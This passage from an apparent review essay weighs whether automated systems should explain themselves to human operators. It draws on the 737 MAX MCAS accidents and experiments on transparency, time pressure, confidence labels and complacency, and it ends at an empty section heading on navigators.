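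The two crashes killed 346 people, not 364 as Skraaning and colleagues report; they may have swapped two digits. According to KNKT, all 189 people on the Lion Air flight died, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of the Ethiopian investigation, gives 157 deaths for the other crash.

They nevertheless treat the crashes as a warning about seeing-through design, not a refutation of it. On this reading, Boeing's mistake was to hide a function that did not meet the requirements for hiding. They suggest the function might have been safe if it had required consistent readings from several sensors, if maintenance had been less prone to error and if other cockpit alerts had not obscured the problem.

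### When hiding a function is defensible

Skraaning and colleagues ask what those requirements are in general but do not answer the question. One way to find them is to compare what a display costs with what it could prevent. Let *p* be the chance, in an hour of operation, that the function goes wrong in a way the display would reveal. Let *L* be the harm if nobody corrects it, and *r* the amount by which the display raises the chance that the operator corrects it in time. If *c* is the harm to be expected from an hour of divided attention, the display is worth having when

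*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Designers can rarely estimate these quantities reliably, but the comparison gives three conditions for hiding a function. Its inputs should be reliable, which keeps *p* low. It should fail safely, which keeps *L* low because the operator can manage without it, as a driver who loses stability control still has an ordinary car. Finally, it should not need a person, which keeps *r* close to zero. But *r* is also zero when the operator is helpless, in which case a display would be useless and the function would still be unsafe.

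MCAS failed on all three counts. It depended on a single sensor. When that sensor was wrong, MCAS kept pushing the nose down instead of dropping out and leaving the pilots with an ordinary aircraft. It also depended on the crew. Boeing's safety analysis relied on them to recognise an unwanted activation, respond within three seconds and trim the aircraft fully. Yet Boeing left MCAS out of the manual, partly because it worked in the background without crew input, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted this. The rule they discussed keeps information out of the manual if it is not directly related to airworthiness or not under the crew's control, which is close to a legal version of the argument for showing less. If a safety analysis relies on the operator as the backup, the function has a human role, and the operator needs to know about it.

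A fault's rarity alone does not justify silence about it either. KNKT reports 25 false or genuine stall warnings during or shortly after take-off across the 737 fleet in 17 years, mostly due to sensor failures. The fleet flew more than 240 million hours in that time, so the rate was roughly one per ten million hours. Even with so low a *p*, saving the pilots' attention was not reason enough to leave them uninformed, because *L* was the loss of everyone on board.

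The comparison also applies only to what operators see while they are working. Reading a manual or training in a simulator takes no attention away from flying. Limited attention may justify keeping continuous updates on MCAS off the cockpit displays, but it did not justify leaving MCAS out of training. An alert that appears only when two sensors disagree also takes almost no attention on a normal flight.

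### Judging the conditions in advance

The most serious objection to showing less is that designers have to decide whether a function meets these conditions before it has been in service, and they may get it wrong. Boeing's engineers, for example, assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake and classed the result as "major". That category did not require the more rigorous analyses that might have exposed the system's dependence on one sensor.

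KNKT found several errors behind this judgement. Boeing raised the limit on MCAS's stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but its simulator tests of a mistaken activation covered only the smaller movement. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully reverse each movement. They never simulated a faulty sensor, which would also have caused the column to shake and conflicting messages to appear. On the accident flight, the captain pulled the column back less than two seconds after the first activation, much as Boeing had expected, but he did not use the electric trim for ten seconds.

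Designers may also find it convenient to conclude that operators need less information. Skraaning and colleagues cite minutes of a Boeing meeting, taken from a congressional inquiry, that record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Boeing at one point considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but later merged it with the failure light for an existing trim system.

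One disaster can't show how often designers misjudge what to hide, because hidden functions that work, like stability control, don't lead to accident investigations. Designers who fail to foresee a fault may also build the wrong display for it. If Boeing had given pilots a display showing why MCAS was acting, it would have used data from the faulty sensor and reported a dangerously high angle of attack, and the shaking control column would have seemed to confirm this. The pilots would at least have known that MCAS was moving the stabiliser, but they would have needed a comparison with the other sensor to learn that the reading was false.

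A designer who is unsure whether a function will ever need help therefore has more reason to show its faults than its reasoning. Someone still has to check whether operators notice the alert and act on it correctly. Skraaning and colleagues know of no way to do this by analysis alone and call for realistic tests with human operators. For a function like MCAS, such a test would have to include the failed sensor, all the alerts that come with it and ordinary airline pilots who don't know what is about to go wrong.

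## Does reading an explanation cost more time than it saves?

Supporters of transparency expect an explanation to save more time than it takes to read, while people who would show less expect the opposite, at least when the operator is in a hurry.

### Fitting an explanation into the time budget

To step in successfully, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, read the relevant parts of the display, decide what to do and do it. If these steps take *n*, *r*, *d* and *a* seconds and the time budget is *B*, the operator acts in time only if

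*n* + *r* + *d* + *a* ≤ *B*.

An explanation increases reading time, *r*, and may reduce decision time, *d*. It saves time only if *d* falls by more than *r* rises. An explanation that takes more time than it saves can still be worth having if it leads to a better decision and the total stays within the time available.

The examples below use illustrative numbers, not measurements, for a driver who has seven seconds to take over and a navigator who has six minutes to judge a turn.

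| Seconds | Driver, no explanation | Driver, explanation | Navigator, no explanation | Navigator, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Read | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Decide | 2 | 1 | 120 | 60 |
| Act | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **4** | **5.5** | **180** | **150** |
| Time budget | 7 | 7 | 360 | 360 |

The explanation, a full sentence on the dashboard, takes the driver 2.5 seconds to read and saves one second of thought. This driver still acts in time, with 1.5 seconds to spare instead of three. A driver who takes 50% longer on every step would need six seconds without the explanation and more than eight with it, and would miss the deadline only because of the explanation.

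Suppose that one driver in five is this slow, and that the explanation raises the share of correct decisions from 85 to 95 per cent. Everyone finishes in time without the explanation, so 85 per cent of drivers respond correctly. If they read it, only 80 per cent finish in time. Since 95 per cent of those respond correctly, the share of all drivers who respond correctly in time falls to 76 per cent, even though the explanation improves decisions.

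A shorter message could save time overall. If the words "stationary lorry" take half a second to read and still save a second of thought, the total falls to 3.5 seconds. A car could also display the explanation before the takeover request, while the driver still has time to read it.

The explanation saves the navigator 30 seconds. Even if it saved no thinking time, the navigator would need only 210 seconds, and a navigator who took 50% longer would need 315. Both fit within six minutes, so the explanation would be worth showing even if it only led to a better decision. The time saving is not guaranteed on a ship, because navigators can take longer to understand a display that discloses more.

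Real values have to come from experiments, but researchers seldom time reading and deciding separately. They usually measure the total time, or how often people decide correctly before a deadline.

### Twenty-five seconds against twelve

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft gave participants managing uninhabited vehicles either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision.

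The experiment is one of a series that use much the same task. The screen shows two vehicles and three figures for each: how long it would take to reach a search area, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Each mission gives these criteria different weights, and conditions such as rain along a vehicle's route change some of the figures. An automated adviser called the Recommender proposes one vehicle, and the participant accepts it or chooses the other.

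*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes the two displays used in one version of the task. The low-transparency display shows participants how much importance the Recommender gave each criterion. The high-transparency display also shows which conditions were taken into account and their predicted effect on each vehicle.

In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, the shorter deadline made participants less accurate in accepting and rejecting advice and increased the workload they reported. With higher transparency, participants were more accurate, trusted the system more and found it more usable. But higher transparency did not offset the harm of the shorter deadline.

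These findings are compatible, as another invented example shows. Suppose that with low transparency, people choose correctly in 80 per cent of missions when they have 25 seconds and in 70 per cent when they have 12. If high transparency adds five percentage points at either deadline, the results rise to 85 and 75 per cent, but the shorter deadline still lowers accuracy by ten points. To offset the time pressure, the more transparent display would have to help more at 12 seconds than at 25, for instance by doing work that people no longer have time to do themselves. Tatasciore and Loft found no such extra benefit, and concluded that time pressure can affect how people process the transparent information itself.

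The better display may still be worth providing when a designer cannot change a short deadline. But the experiment does not support giving operators less time because their display is better. In the invented example, people with the better display and 12 seconds do worse than people with the poorer display and 25 seconds.

The result is also some evidence against showing less. If the extra reading took more time than it was worth, high transparency should have been harmful at 12 seconds, but Tatasciore and Loft report no such reversal. However, their participants could spend nearly all of the 12 seconds reading and deciding, because they already knew a decision was due and only had to choose between two plans. The driver in the table has five seconds to read and decide.

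In the experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the researchers set the decision time, so the results cannot show whether transparency made people faster. The paper reports that transparency improved accuracy more by helping people accept correct advice than by helping them reject incorrect advice.

A busy operator may be in a similar position to one with a short deadline. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that transparency also failed to offset the loss of accuracy in an earlier experiment where participants had to do other work at the same time.

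### Deciding faster by checking less

In their 2021 experiment, Loft and colleagues let participants work at their own pace. Participants again chose vehicles with the help of an imperfect adviser, but a wrong choice cost them more money on some missions than on others. They could check the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty.

When more money was at stake, participants checked more often, reported a higher workload and were more likely to reject incorrect advice. They also took longer to decide, but only when transparency was low. Higher transparency reduced the use of the calculator but did not change workload or make decisions more accurate.

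In the inequality, *d* fell by more than *r* rose. The display may have replaced some of the participants' calculations, but they decided no better with more information, which suggests that some of them put less effort into checking than they could have. They also had a reason to skip the calculator, because using it cost them money, whereas a navigator who can check a system's advice by looking out of the window would lose only time.

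In later experiments, transparency also saved time. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. With higher transparency, they made correct decisions faster, were more accurate and reported a lower workload. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their experiments that used this task, they also found faster correct decisions and a lower workload on average. They excluded the experiment with the 25- and 12-second deadlines when calculating decision times.

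These averages cover only the decisions that participants got right. In the two experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues published in 2025, the Recommender was right on 80 per cent of missions, so most correct decisions were acceptances. The averages therefore mainly measure how quickly people accept good advice rather than how quickly they recognise bad advice. In the pooled results, transparency also made people readier to agree with the system. This may account for part of the speed, since the task combines explanations with recommendations. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately.

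Practice also seems to matter. In the second of the 2025 experiments, 88 students completed three blocks of 50 missions. In the first block, students with high transparency decided no faster than those with low transparency, but in the last block, those with high transparency decided faster and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. These comparisons are between separate groups of roughly 30 people, so they are only moderate evidence, but it makes sense that people need to learn where to look and what they can ignore.

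An operator who sees an explanation only in a rare emergency is more like a student in the first block, even after years in the job. Reading the explanation would then delay the operator most when time is shortest. Regular use of the same display, in simulator training or routine operation, could reduce that delay.

How much time an explanation takes or saves may also differ between people. According to *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), people's ability to process and use transparency information may depend on their attention control. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes this as the ability to stay focused on relevant information and disengage from distractions. A display could therefore make people faster on average without helping everyone, and the person on duty in a control room or on a ship's bridge may be someone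 it does not help.

### Letting the operator choose what to read

A possible solution is to show a simple display and let operators ask for the reasons when they need them, which could save reading time when they do not. Tatasciore and colleagues also expected this to help because people might process information more thoroughly when they have chosen to see it.

Two experiments tested this, one with 73 students and the other with 88. Each student completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency and 50 with a choice between the two. The extra information appeared immediately and caused no significant clutter, so the only drawback of choosing it was the effort of reading it.

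Students asked for high transparency on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. Having the choice did not make students more accurate than they were with either fixed display in either experiment. In the first experiment, students reported a higher workload when they could choose, perhaps because choosing is itself a task. This increase did not appear in the second experiment, where workload was measured after every mission.

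Students in the first experiment rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a level of transparency. Missions for which they chose high transparency had an average rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. But they chose high transparency about equally often whether the financial risk was high (40 per cent) or low (37 per cent), although they knew that mistakes on high-risk missions would reduce their bonus more.

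One problem with giving explanations only on request is that an operator may be able to see that a case is difficult but can't see in advance that the system has got an easy case wrong. In these experiments, the Recommender sometimes overlooked a relevant condition, such as rain on a vehicle's route. The high-transparency graph revealed the mistake because it had no symbol for rain. Students who thought the mission was easy and did not ask for the graph could not see that the symbol was missing.

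Tatasciore and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that students asked for too little information. Students chose high transparency mostly on difficult missions, and some students chose it far more often than others, so the researchers could not meaningfully compare accuracy with and without it.

The researchers also describe an earlier experiment in which choice did save time. One group requested information as they needed it, while another had to step through all of it in a fixed order. The first group asked for high transparency on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster than the second group, with similar accuracy, and trusted the system more. The two sets of results are consistent if the main benefit of choice is that people can skip information. People can also skip information on a fixed display by not reading it, but not when the system makes them step through every item.

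Another option is to replace some of the reading with a quick signal of when to read carefully. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, about half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. When it was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more advice, both correct and incorrect. On average, the signal did not improve their accuracy or speed.

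### Explanations while events continue

The facts in the vehicle task stay the same while the participant reads, but on a ship or in a car they change. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, studied a decision in which the evidence builds up over time. They recruited 128 people online and excluded two who had not paid attention. Participants moved their own ship one step at a time and watched six others to find the one that was following or approaching it. All the ships sometimes moved at random, so participants had to remember several moves to recognise a pattern.

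In one experiment, an automated aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation of why the aid had chosen that ship. The highlighting made people faster and more accurate, although they still did not perform as well as they could have. The written explanation had little effect on any aspect of their performance.

Patton and colleagues had anticipated that printed explanations might compete with the task for people's attention, and the result is consistent with this. A simpler possibility is that once the aid had told participants which ship to look at, the reason added little that they could use. In that case, *d* in the inequality would already have been short, so the explanation could save little time.

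### An experiment with Army aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), tested 24 qualified US Army aviators, who regularly work under pressure and had an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators performed four tasks at once on a desktop computer. They had to press a button within five seconds of a warning light coming on, retune a radio when they heard their call sign, keep a moving circle on a target with a joystick, and manage fuel levels in two tanks.

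A program estimated the aviators' workload from the combination of tasks they were doing and took over a task when the estimate became too high. In the transparent version, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the program would act, and let the aviators adjust how the program made its decisions. In the opaque version, they saw only the switches that turned automation on or off. The researchers also compared voluntary handover, where the program suggested a change and the aviator decided whether to make it, with forced handover, where the program made the change and the aviator had no control over it. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations.

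Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and reduced situation awareness. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handover for demanding flights, and explanations mainly for training or on request. However, their own averages do not support showing less. The table below combines the two kinds of handover and flips back the scales that the researchers had reversed, so higher scores mean better performance in every row except the first.

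| Average result | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Responding to warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Foreseeing what comes next (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

In questionnaires, the aviators rated their workload almost the same with both displays (p = 0.765). Of the individual workload measures, only multitasking and responding to the lights differed significantly, and both were better with the transparent display. The aviators understood the current situation less well with the transparent display but were much better at foreseeing what would come next. The report's summary states the opposite about foresight, but its conclusion states that transparency supports it.

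It is hard to tell whether the text or the table is wrong. Vogl and colleagues combined ten workload measures into statistical components, and the direction of such components is arbitrary, so they may have interpreted one in reverse. A labelling error in the table could also explain the contradiction. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is poor evidence that explanations overload pilots.

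The measure of foresight also has a weakness. One question was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with predicting what an aircraft or its automation will do.

The results for handover are more consistent. When the aviators controlled the handover, they averaged 0.84 on the questions about understanding and 69 on the radio task, compared with 0.64 and 44 when the program imposed it. One of the questions may explain part of the difference in understanding, because it asked which tasks had recently been automated, and people are likely to remember a switch they operated themselves. Voluntary handover also gives operators another decision to make. A reactor crew may have time to approve a change, but a car about to leave the conditions it can handle may not be able to wait for its driver's consent.

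### What the laboratory tasks leave out

Apart from the aviators, most of these participants were undergraduates or people recruited online. Participants whose task was to choose vehicles worked at a single screen and spent almost no time noticing or acting, so the experiments mainly measure the trade-off between time spent reading and time spent deciding. For a driver, noticing and acting could take up much of the available time.

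A late or wrong answer also had mild consequences. Students in the recent vehicle experiments could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, and the next mission began regardless of what they chose. Even the aviators faced no danger and felt no motion. Vogl and colleagues say their findings need testing in more realistic simulators and in aircraft.

Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that managing real uninhabited vehicles involves more complex information and more simultaneous work. Their students were also still improving when the experiments ended, and experts might use the displays differently. A navigator with twenty years at sea might read the reason for a turn much faster than a student could, but might also have already worked it out from the radar. An explanation might therefore take experts less time to read but also help them less, so the students' results cannot show whether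 experts would benefit more or less overall.

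## Does disclosure help people catch the system's errors?

An operator who decides in time can still make the wrong decision. Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance system proposes a turn and labels a ferry as the reason, but has missed a trawler further to starboard. One navigator might notice that the trawler has no label and reject the turn, while another might find the reason sensible and stop looking for other vessels.

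The same display could have both effects, so the dispute is about which is more common. Average accuracy can't show which, because a display can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the system more often, whether the system is right or wrong.

### Telling right advice from wrong

Researchers separate these effects with signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and how far they lean towards accepting or rejecting it. They call accepting correct advice a hit and rejecting incorrect advice a correct rejection. The table below uses invented numbers for a system that gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right.

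| | No explanation | Explanation that only persuades | Explanation that informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 48 | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| **Correct decisions** | **64** | **76** | **80** |
| Wrong advice accepted | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Bias, *c* | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The last two rows come from the share of right advice that people accept, *H*, and the share of wrong advice that they accept, *F*:

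*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Sensitivity is zero when people accept wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative *c* means they lean towards agreeing with the advice.

People given the persuasive explanation make 12 more correct decisions than people given no explanation, but they also accept twice as many of the system's errors. They agree with the system more often without being any better at judging its advice. Someone who accepted all the advice without checking it would make 80 correct decisions, as many as people given the informative explanation, but would miss all 20 errors.

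Leaning towards agreement is not a mistake in itself. If *p* is the chance that a piece of advice is right, an operator who wants to minimise expected harm should accept it when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (harm from accepting wrong advice) / (harm from rejecting right advice).

If accepting wrong advice from the system does as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the operator should accept any advice that is more likely right than wrong. If accepting wrong advice would cause a collision, and a collision is 50 times as bad as the unnecessary change of plan that comes from rejecting correct advice, the operator should be about 98 per cent sure the advice is right before accepting it. The same bias towards accepting advice could therefore be sensible when choosing a delivery route but reckless on a ship's bridge.

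### When more agreement helps

Suppose an operator accepts a share *k* of the advice without checking it and decides the rest alone. If the system is right with probability *R* and the unaided operator with probability *U*, the operator's accuracy is

*kR* + (1 − *k*)*U*.

Accepting more of a system's advice raises an operator's accuracy only if the system is right more often than the operator would be alone. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, following it more often helps an operator who would be right 70 per cent of the time alone, but it lowers the accuracy of one who would be right 90 per cent of the time.

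Whether the system or the operator is better can also change from one case to the next. A collision-avoidance system may be better than any navigator at judging how closely two ships will pass, but worse at recognising a small boat that its radar has missed. A navigator should then rely on it for the first task but not the second, and a display that made navigators agree with the system more often on both could do harm even if the system was better on average.

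### Reasons and complacency in a simulated convoy

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether showing people an agent's reasons reduces complacency, measured by how often they accepted wrong advice. Sixty people, mostly in their twenties or younger, supervised a convoy of three military vehicles in a simulator. Over three missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants also watched for threats on camera feeds and answered questions from their commander.

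The commander's messages contained what participants needed to catch the mistakes, such as news that a hazard on the map had cleared. One group of 20 participants saw only RoboLeader's recommendation. Another group also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason, and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report that the reason was based on.

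In a second experiment, 60 other people did the same job with more information. The map now showed hazards on the alternative route as well as the current one, and RoboLeader's reasons covered both routes and how it had weighed them.

| RoboLeader's message | Wrong advice accepted, less map information (of 6) | Right advice rejected, less map information (of 12) | Wrong advice accepted, more map information (of 6) |
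|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| With the reason and the age of the report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

In the first experiment, people accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions when they were given no reasons, and about a fifth when they were given reasons. They rejected correct suggestions about as often in both cases. Calculated from these averages, sensitivity (how well people told correct suggestions from wrong ones) rose from about 1.4 to 2.2, and the bias towards agreeing shrank from −0.8 to −0.2.

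Adding the age of the report undid much of the gain. Wright and colleagues think the age made the message ambiguous, so participants deferred to the agent. A person who reads that a bomb report is six hours old may not know whether the report is unreliable or whether RoboLeader has already accounted for its age.

Participants who saw both the reason and the age of the report rated the system as more usable than those who saw only the reason, which is surprising if the extra detail confused them. The detail may instead have made the advice look better researched. Either way, adding one item changed how people used the rest of the message.

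The group that caught the most errors also trusted RoboLeader the least. Their trust ratings averaged 54 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 59 for people who saw no reason and 62 for people who saw both the reason and the report's age. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was statistically significant. The group with the highest trust rating missed more than twice as many errors as the group with the lowest, so a designer who chose a display by its trust ratings would have picked a worse one for catching errors.

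In the second experiment, the differences in how much wrong advice people accepted were not significant. Even without reasons, participants accepted an average of only 1.00 wrong suggestions out of six, a large drop from 3.25 in the first experiment. Different people took part in the two experiments, so this comparison is less secure than those within each experiment. Information about the road ahead seems to have helped people catch errors at least as much as information about the agent's reasoning.

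Neither experiment put much pressure on participants to decide quickly. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, after which the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it. In the first experiment, participants took about eight seconds on average to decide, whichever message they saw.

### Evidence that explanations also persuade

Other experiments suggest that disclosure can make people worse at catching errors. In a 2024 experiment described by the University of Nottingham, 90 people solved traffic-route problems with advice from an AI system. Those who saw reasons for its recommendations behaved more complacently than those who did not. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also discusses a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues with uninhabited vehicles. Higher transparency made people in that experiment accept more wrong advice and made them worse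 at telling wrong advice from right.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a mix of the two effects. Its participants chose between two vehicles with help from the Recommender, which was right on 75 per cent of missions. The averages below are for the 64 students who saw no information about the Recommender's confidence.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
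| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias, *c* | −0.23 | −0.40 |

With high transparency, students were better at telling right advice from wrong (sensitivity), but also more inclined to accept advice whether it was right or wrong (bias). Both changes led them to accept more of the right advice, but their effects on wrong advice almost cancelled out. The formulas suggest that students would have rejected roughly five percentage points more of the wrong advice if sensitivity had risen by the same amount with no change in bias.

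The same students had been right on 84 per cent of 20 practice missions without advice, so following the Recommender blindly would have made them less accurate. With low transparency, the advice saved them around two seconds per correct decision but did not make them more accurate, as they were right about 82 per cent of the time. With high transparency they were right about 86.5 per cent of the time. The practice missions came first, when the students had the least experience, so their unaided accuracy might have risen with time.

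Reasons may have helped much more in the convoy task than in the vehicle task because the errors were easier to notice. In the convoy task, the agent named a hazard and the commander reported in a message that it had cleared, so the two statements contradicted each other. In the vehicle task, students often had to notice that a symbol was missing from a graph or that a number on it was wrong. Noticing that something is missing takes a deliberate search, and people have little motive to search when the advice looks reasonable. The navigator with the missing trawler has the same problem.

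People may also check less carefully when a system rarely fails. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that, in the experiment where Gegoff and colleagues varied reliability, higher transparency helped people reject wrong advice only when the system was less reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that participants did not look closely enough at the extra information when they expected the system to be right.

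### Showing how confident the system is

The confidence labels in the vehicle experiment could have prompted students to search when it was most worthwhile. The 67 students who saw the labels learned in training that "highly" confident meant 90 per cent and "somewhat" confident meant 60 per cent, and the labels were accurate.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
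| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias, *c* | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The students agreed more readily with the system's advice on missions labelled high confidence and were more sceptical on those labelled low confidence. But their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct advice from incorrect, did not differ significantly between the two. Half of the missions carried each label, so the shifts in agreement roughly cancelled out, which may explain why the labels brought no benefit on average.

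The low-confidence label changed the students' behaviour by about the same amount with either display. The researchers had expected it to lead people to consult the more transparent display, where they could find the error. Perhaps the students treated the label as a reason to doubt the conclusion rather than to examine the steps that led to it.

The change in bias was reasonable, because advice that is right nine times out of ten should be accepted more often than advice that is right six times out of ten. With the highly confident advice, students made correct decisions about 88 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 90 per cent they would have achieved by accepting all of it. An operator who must catch every error would still have to check the advice, and the students missed more than a third of its errors.

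Confidence labels have worked better when they strongly indicated whether the system's advice was right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts its results with a 2006 experiment in which McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots advice about ice on their aircraft. When that system reported low confidence, it was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by always doing the opposite of what it advised. Some did, and rejected the advice even when it was right.

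Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found no benefit from confidence ratings. Participants steered a ship on a screen to avoid another ship, with advice from an aid called Caskade. In the experiment on confidence, 56 students each faced 32 problems that required a turn, and Caskade recommended the wrong direction in eight. Half of the students saw Caskade's confidence as a percentage.

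Students who saw the percentage accepted 76 per cent of the right advice and 61 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 75 per cent and 51 per cent among those who did not see it. Neither difference was significant, and the larger one was towards accepting more wrong advice, not less. With only eight errors per person, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on how many errors people caught.

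The percentages also gave students little indication of how often Caskade was wrong. On the easiest problems, where it was never wrong, it showed a confidence of 75 to 80 per cent. On the hardest, where it was wrong 41 per cent of the time, the confidence shown was only about ten points lower, at 65 to 69 per cent.

Students became more cautious on hard problems anyway. Across both groups, they followed 81 per cent of the advice on easy problems, 73 per cent on medium ones and 64 per cent on hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would rely on the aid more when they found a problem difficult. They think students learned where Caskade tended to fail from the feedback after each problem. If so, students already knew most of what they could have learned from the percentage.

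Rejecting wrong advice did not make the ships safer in this task. When students followed wrong advice, the ships passed about 57 pixels apart on average, compared with 21 when they rejected it. Caskade's definition of the best turn combined distance with efficiency and the rules of navigation, so some advice may have counted as wrong even though it was safe. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when people agree with an aid than of whether catching its errors prevents collisions.

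### Explaining the system before the task

The other experiment by Pharmer and colleagues tested an explanation that takes no time to read during the task. Before the task, 72 students learned that Caskade based its recommendations on how far apart the ships would pass, how far the ship would deviate from its course, and whether the turn followed the rules of navigation. The rules favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship. Caskade gave each possible turn a penalty between 0 and 1 on each of the three factors and recommended the turn with the lower total, but the students did not learn this formula.

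The instructions were meant to keep people from refusing correct advice to turn left, as they often had in a 2020 experiment with an earlier version of Caskade that did not take the rules into account. If people knew that the aid had taken the rules into account and still recommended a left turn, they might conclude that there was a good reason for it.

Pharmer and colleagues report that the students followed 72 per cent of the correct advice to turn, compared with 66 per cent in 2020. For left turns, the figure rose from 48 to 61 per cent. Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 85 to 68 per cent. A short explanation beforehand seems to have made people more willing to follow good advice and more likely to catch bad advice.

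There are several reasons to doubt this. Pharmer and colleagues compared two experiments carried out at different times instead of randomly assigning people to receive the explanation or not. They had also added the rules to the aid's calculations, so people may have agreed with it more because its advice was different. In their introduction, they give other figures for 2020, with 71 per cent agreement overall and 63 per cent for left turns. Compared with those figures, the explanation made almost no difference. The two sets of figures may cover different problems, but the researchers do not explain the discrepancy.

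The paper's conclusions about safety also conflict. According to the discussion of this experiment, greater agreement led to safer manoeuvres, but according to the general discussion, the distances between ships were no better than in 2020. A possible explanation in the general discussion is that Caskade was only slightly more accurate than people working alone. If so, following it more often could not have improved results much.

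The fall in acceptance of wrong advice is also less impressive than it looks. Each student saw only four errors. The students accepted 68 per cent of the wrong advice and 72 per cent of the right advice, a sensitivity of about 0.1, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

### What to teach in advance and what to show

Across these experiments, people caught errors best when they could compare something specific from the system with a fact they had from elsewhere. A reason helped the convoy supervisors because they could check it against the commander's message, and the missions tested by Mercado and colleagues worked in much the same way. Marking the vessels that a system has detected should help for the same reason. Confidence ratings mainly changed how often people agreed with the system. Showing the age of a report without guidance on how to interpret it made matters worse.

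To catch a system's errors, operators need a second source of information to compare it with. An explanation based only on the system's own data would repeat any errors in that data. This would have happened with the 737 MAX's faulty sensor, and it would happen in a car that had misread the road. In such cases, more disclosure could encourage the passive decisions that Madsen and colleagues saw among navigators.

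Explaining a system beforehand means operators don't have to read the explanation during the task, but it works only for facts that stay the same from one case to the next. A navigator can learn ashore which sensors a collision-avoidance system uses and which rules it follows, but not whether it has detected the trawler now two miles ahead. The explanation in the Caskade experiment was entirely general, so it could make students more willing to accept left turns but could not show them which left turns were wrong.

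General knowledge would be more useful for catching errors if it concerned conditions that operators can recognise. Suppose a navigator has learned that the system often misses small wooden boats because they reflect radar poorly. When the navigator sees one, the display only has to show whether the boat has a mark, which takes far less time to read than a full account of why the ship is turning. Similarly, the convoy supervisors might have made better use of a report's age if they had learned how quickly such reports go out of date.

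None of these experiments tested that combination. Pharmer and colleagues also did not measure whether their instructions made decisions faster, so the time saving is plausible but unproven. A proper test would give everyone the same aid and a real deadline, and randomly assign people to learn about the aid's weaknesses beforehand, read about them during the task, or do both. It should also include a long delay between the instruction and the task. The students used Caskade in the same 45-minute session in which they read about it, but a navigator may need to remember a system's weaknesses months after the course.

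## Navigators supervising automatic collision avoidance

A navigator often has several minutes to judge what a collision-avoidance system is doing, so a display that takes longer to read may still be worth having. Studies that use simplified ship tasks, such as *When Transparency Fails* by Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), cannot show whether it is, because their participants were not navigators. Koen van de Merwe and colleagues in Norway studied navigators, first by watching and interviewing them and later in an experiment.

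### What the navigator has to judge

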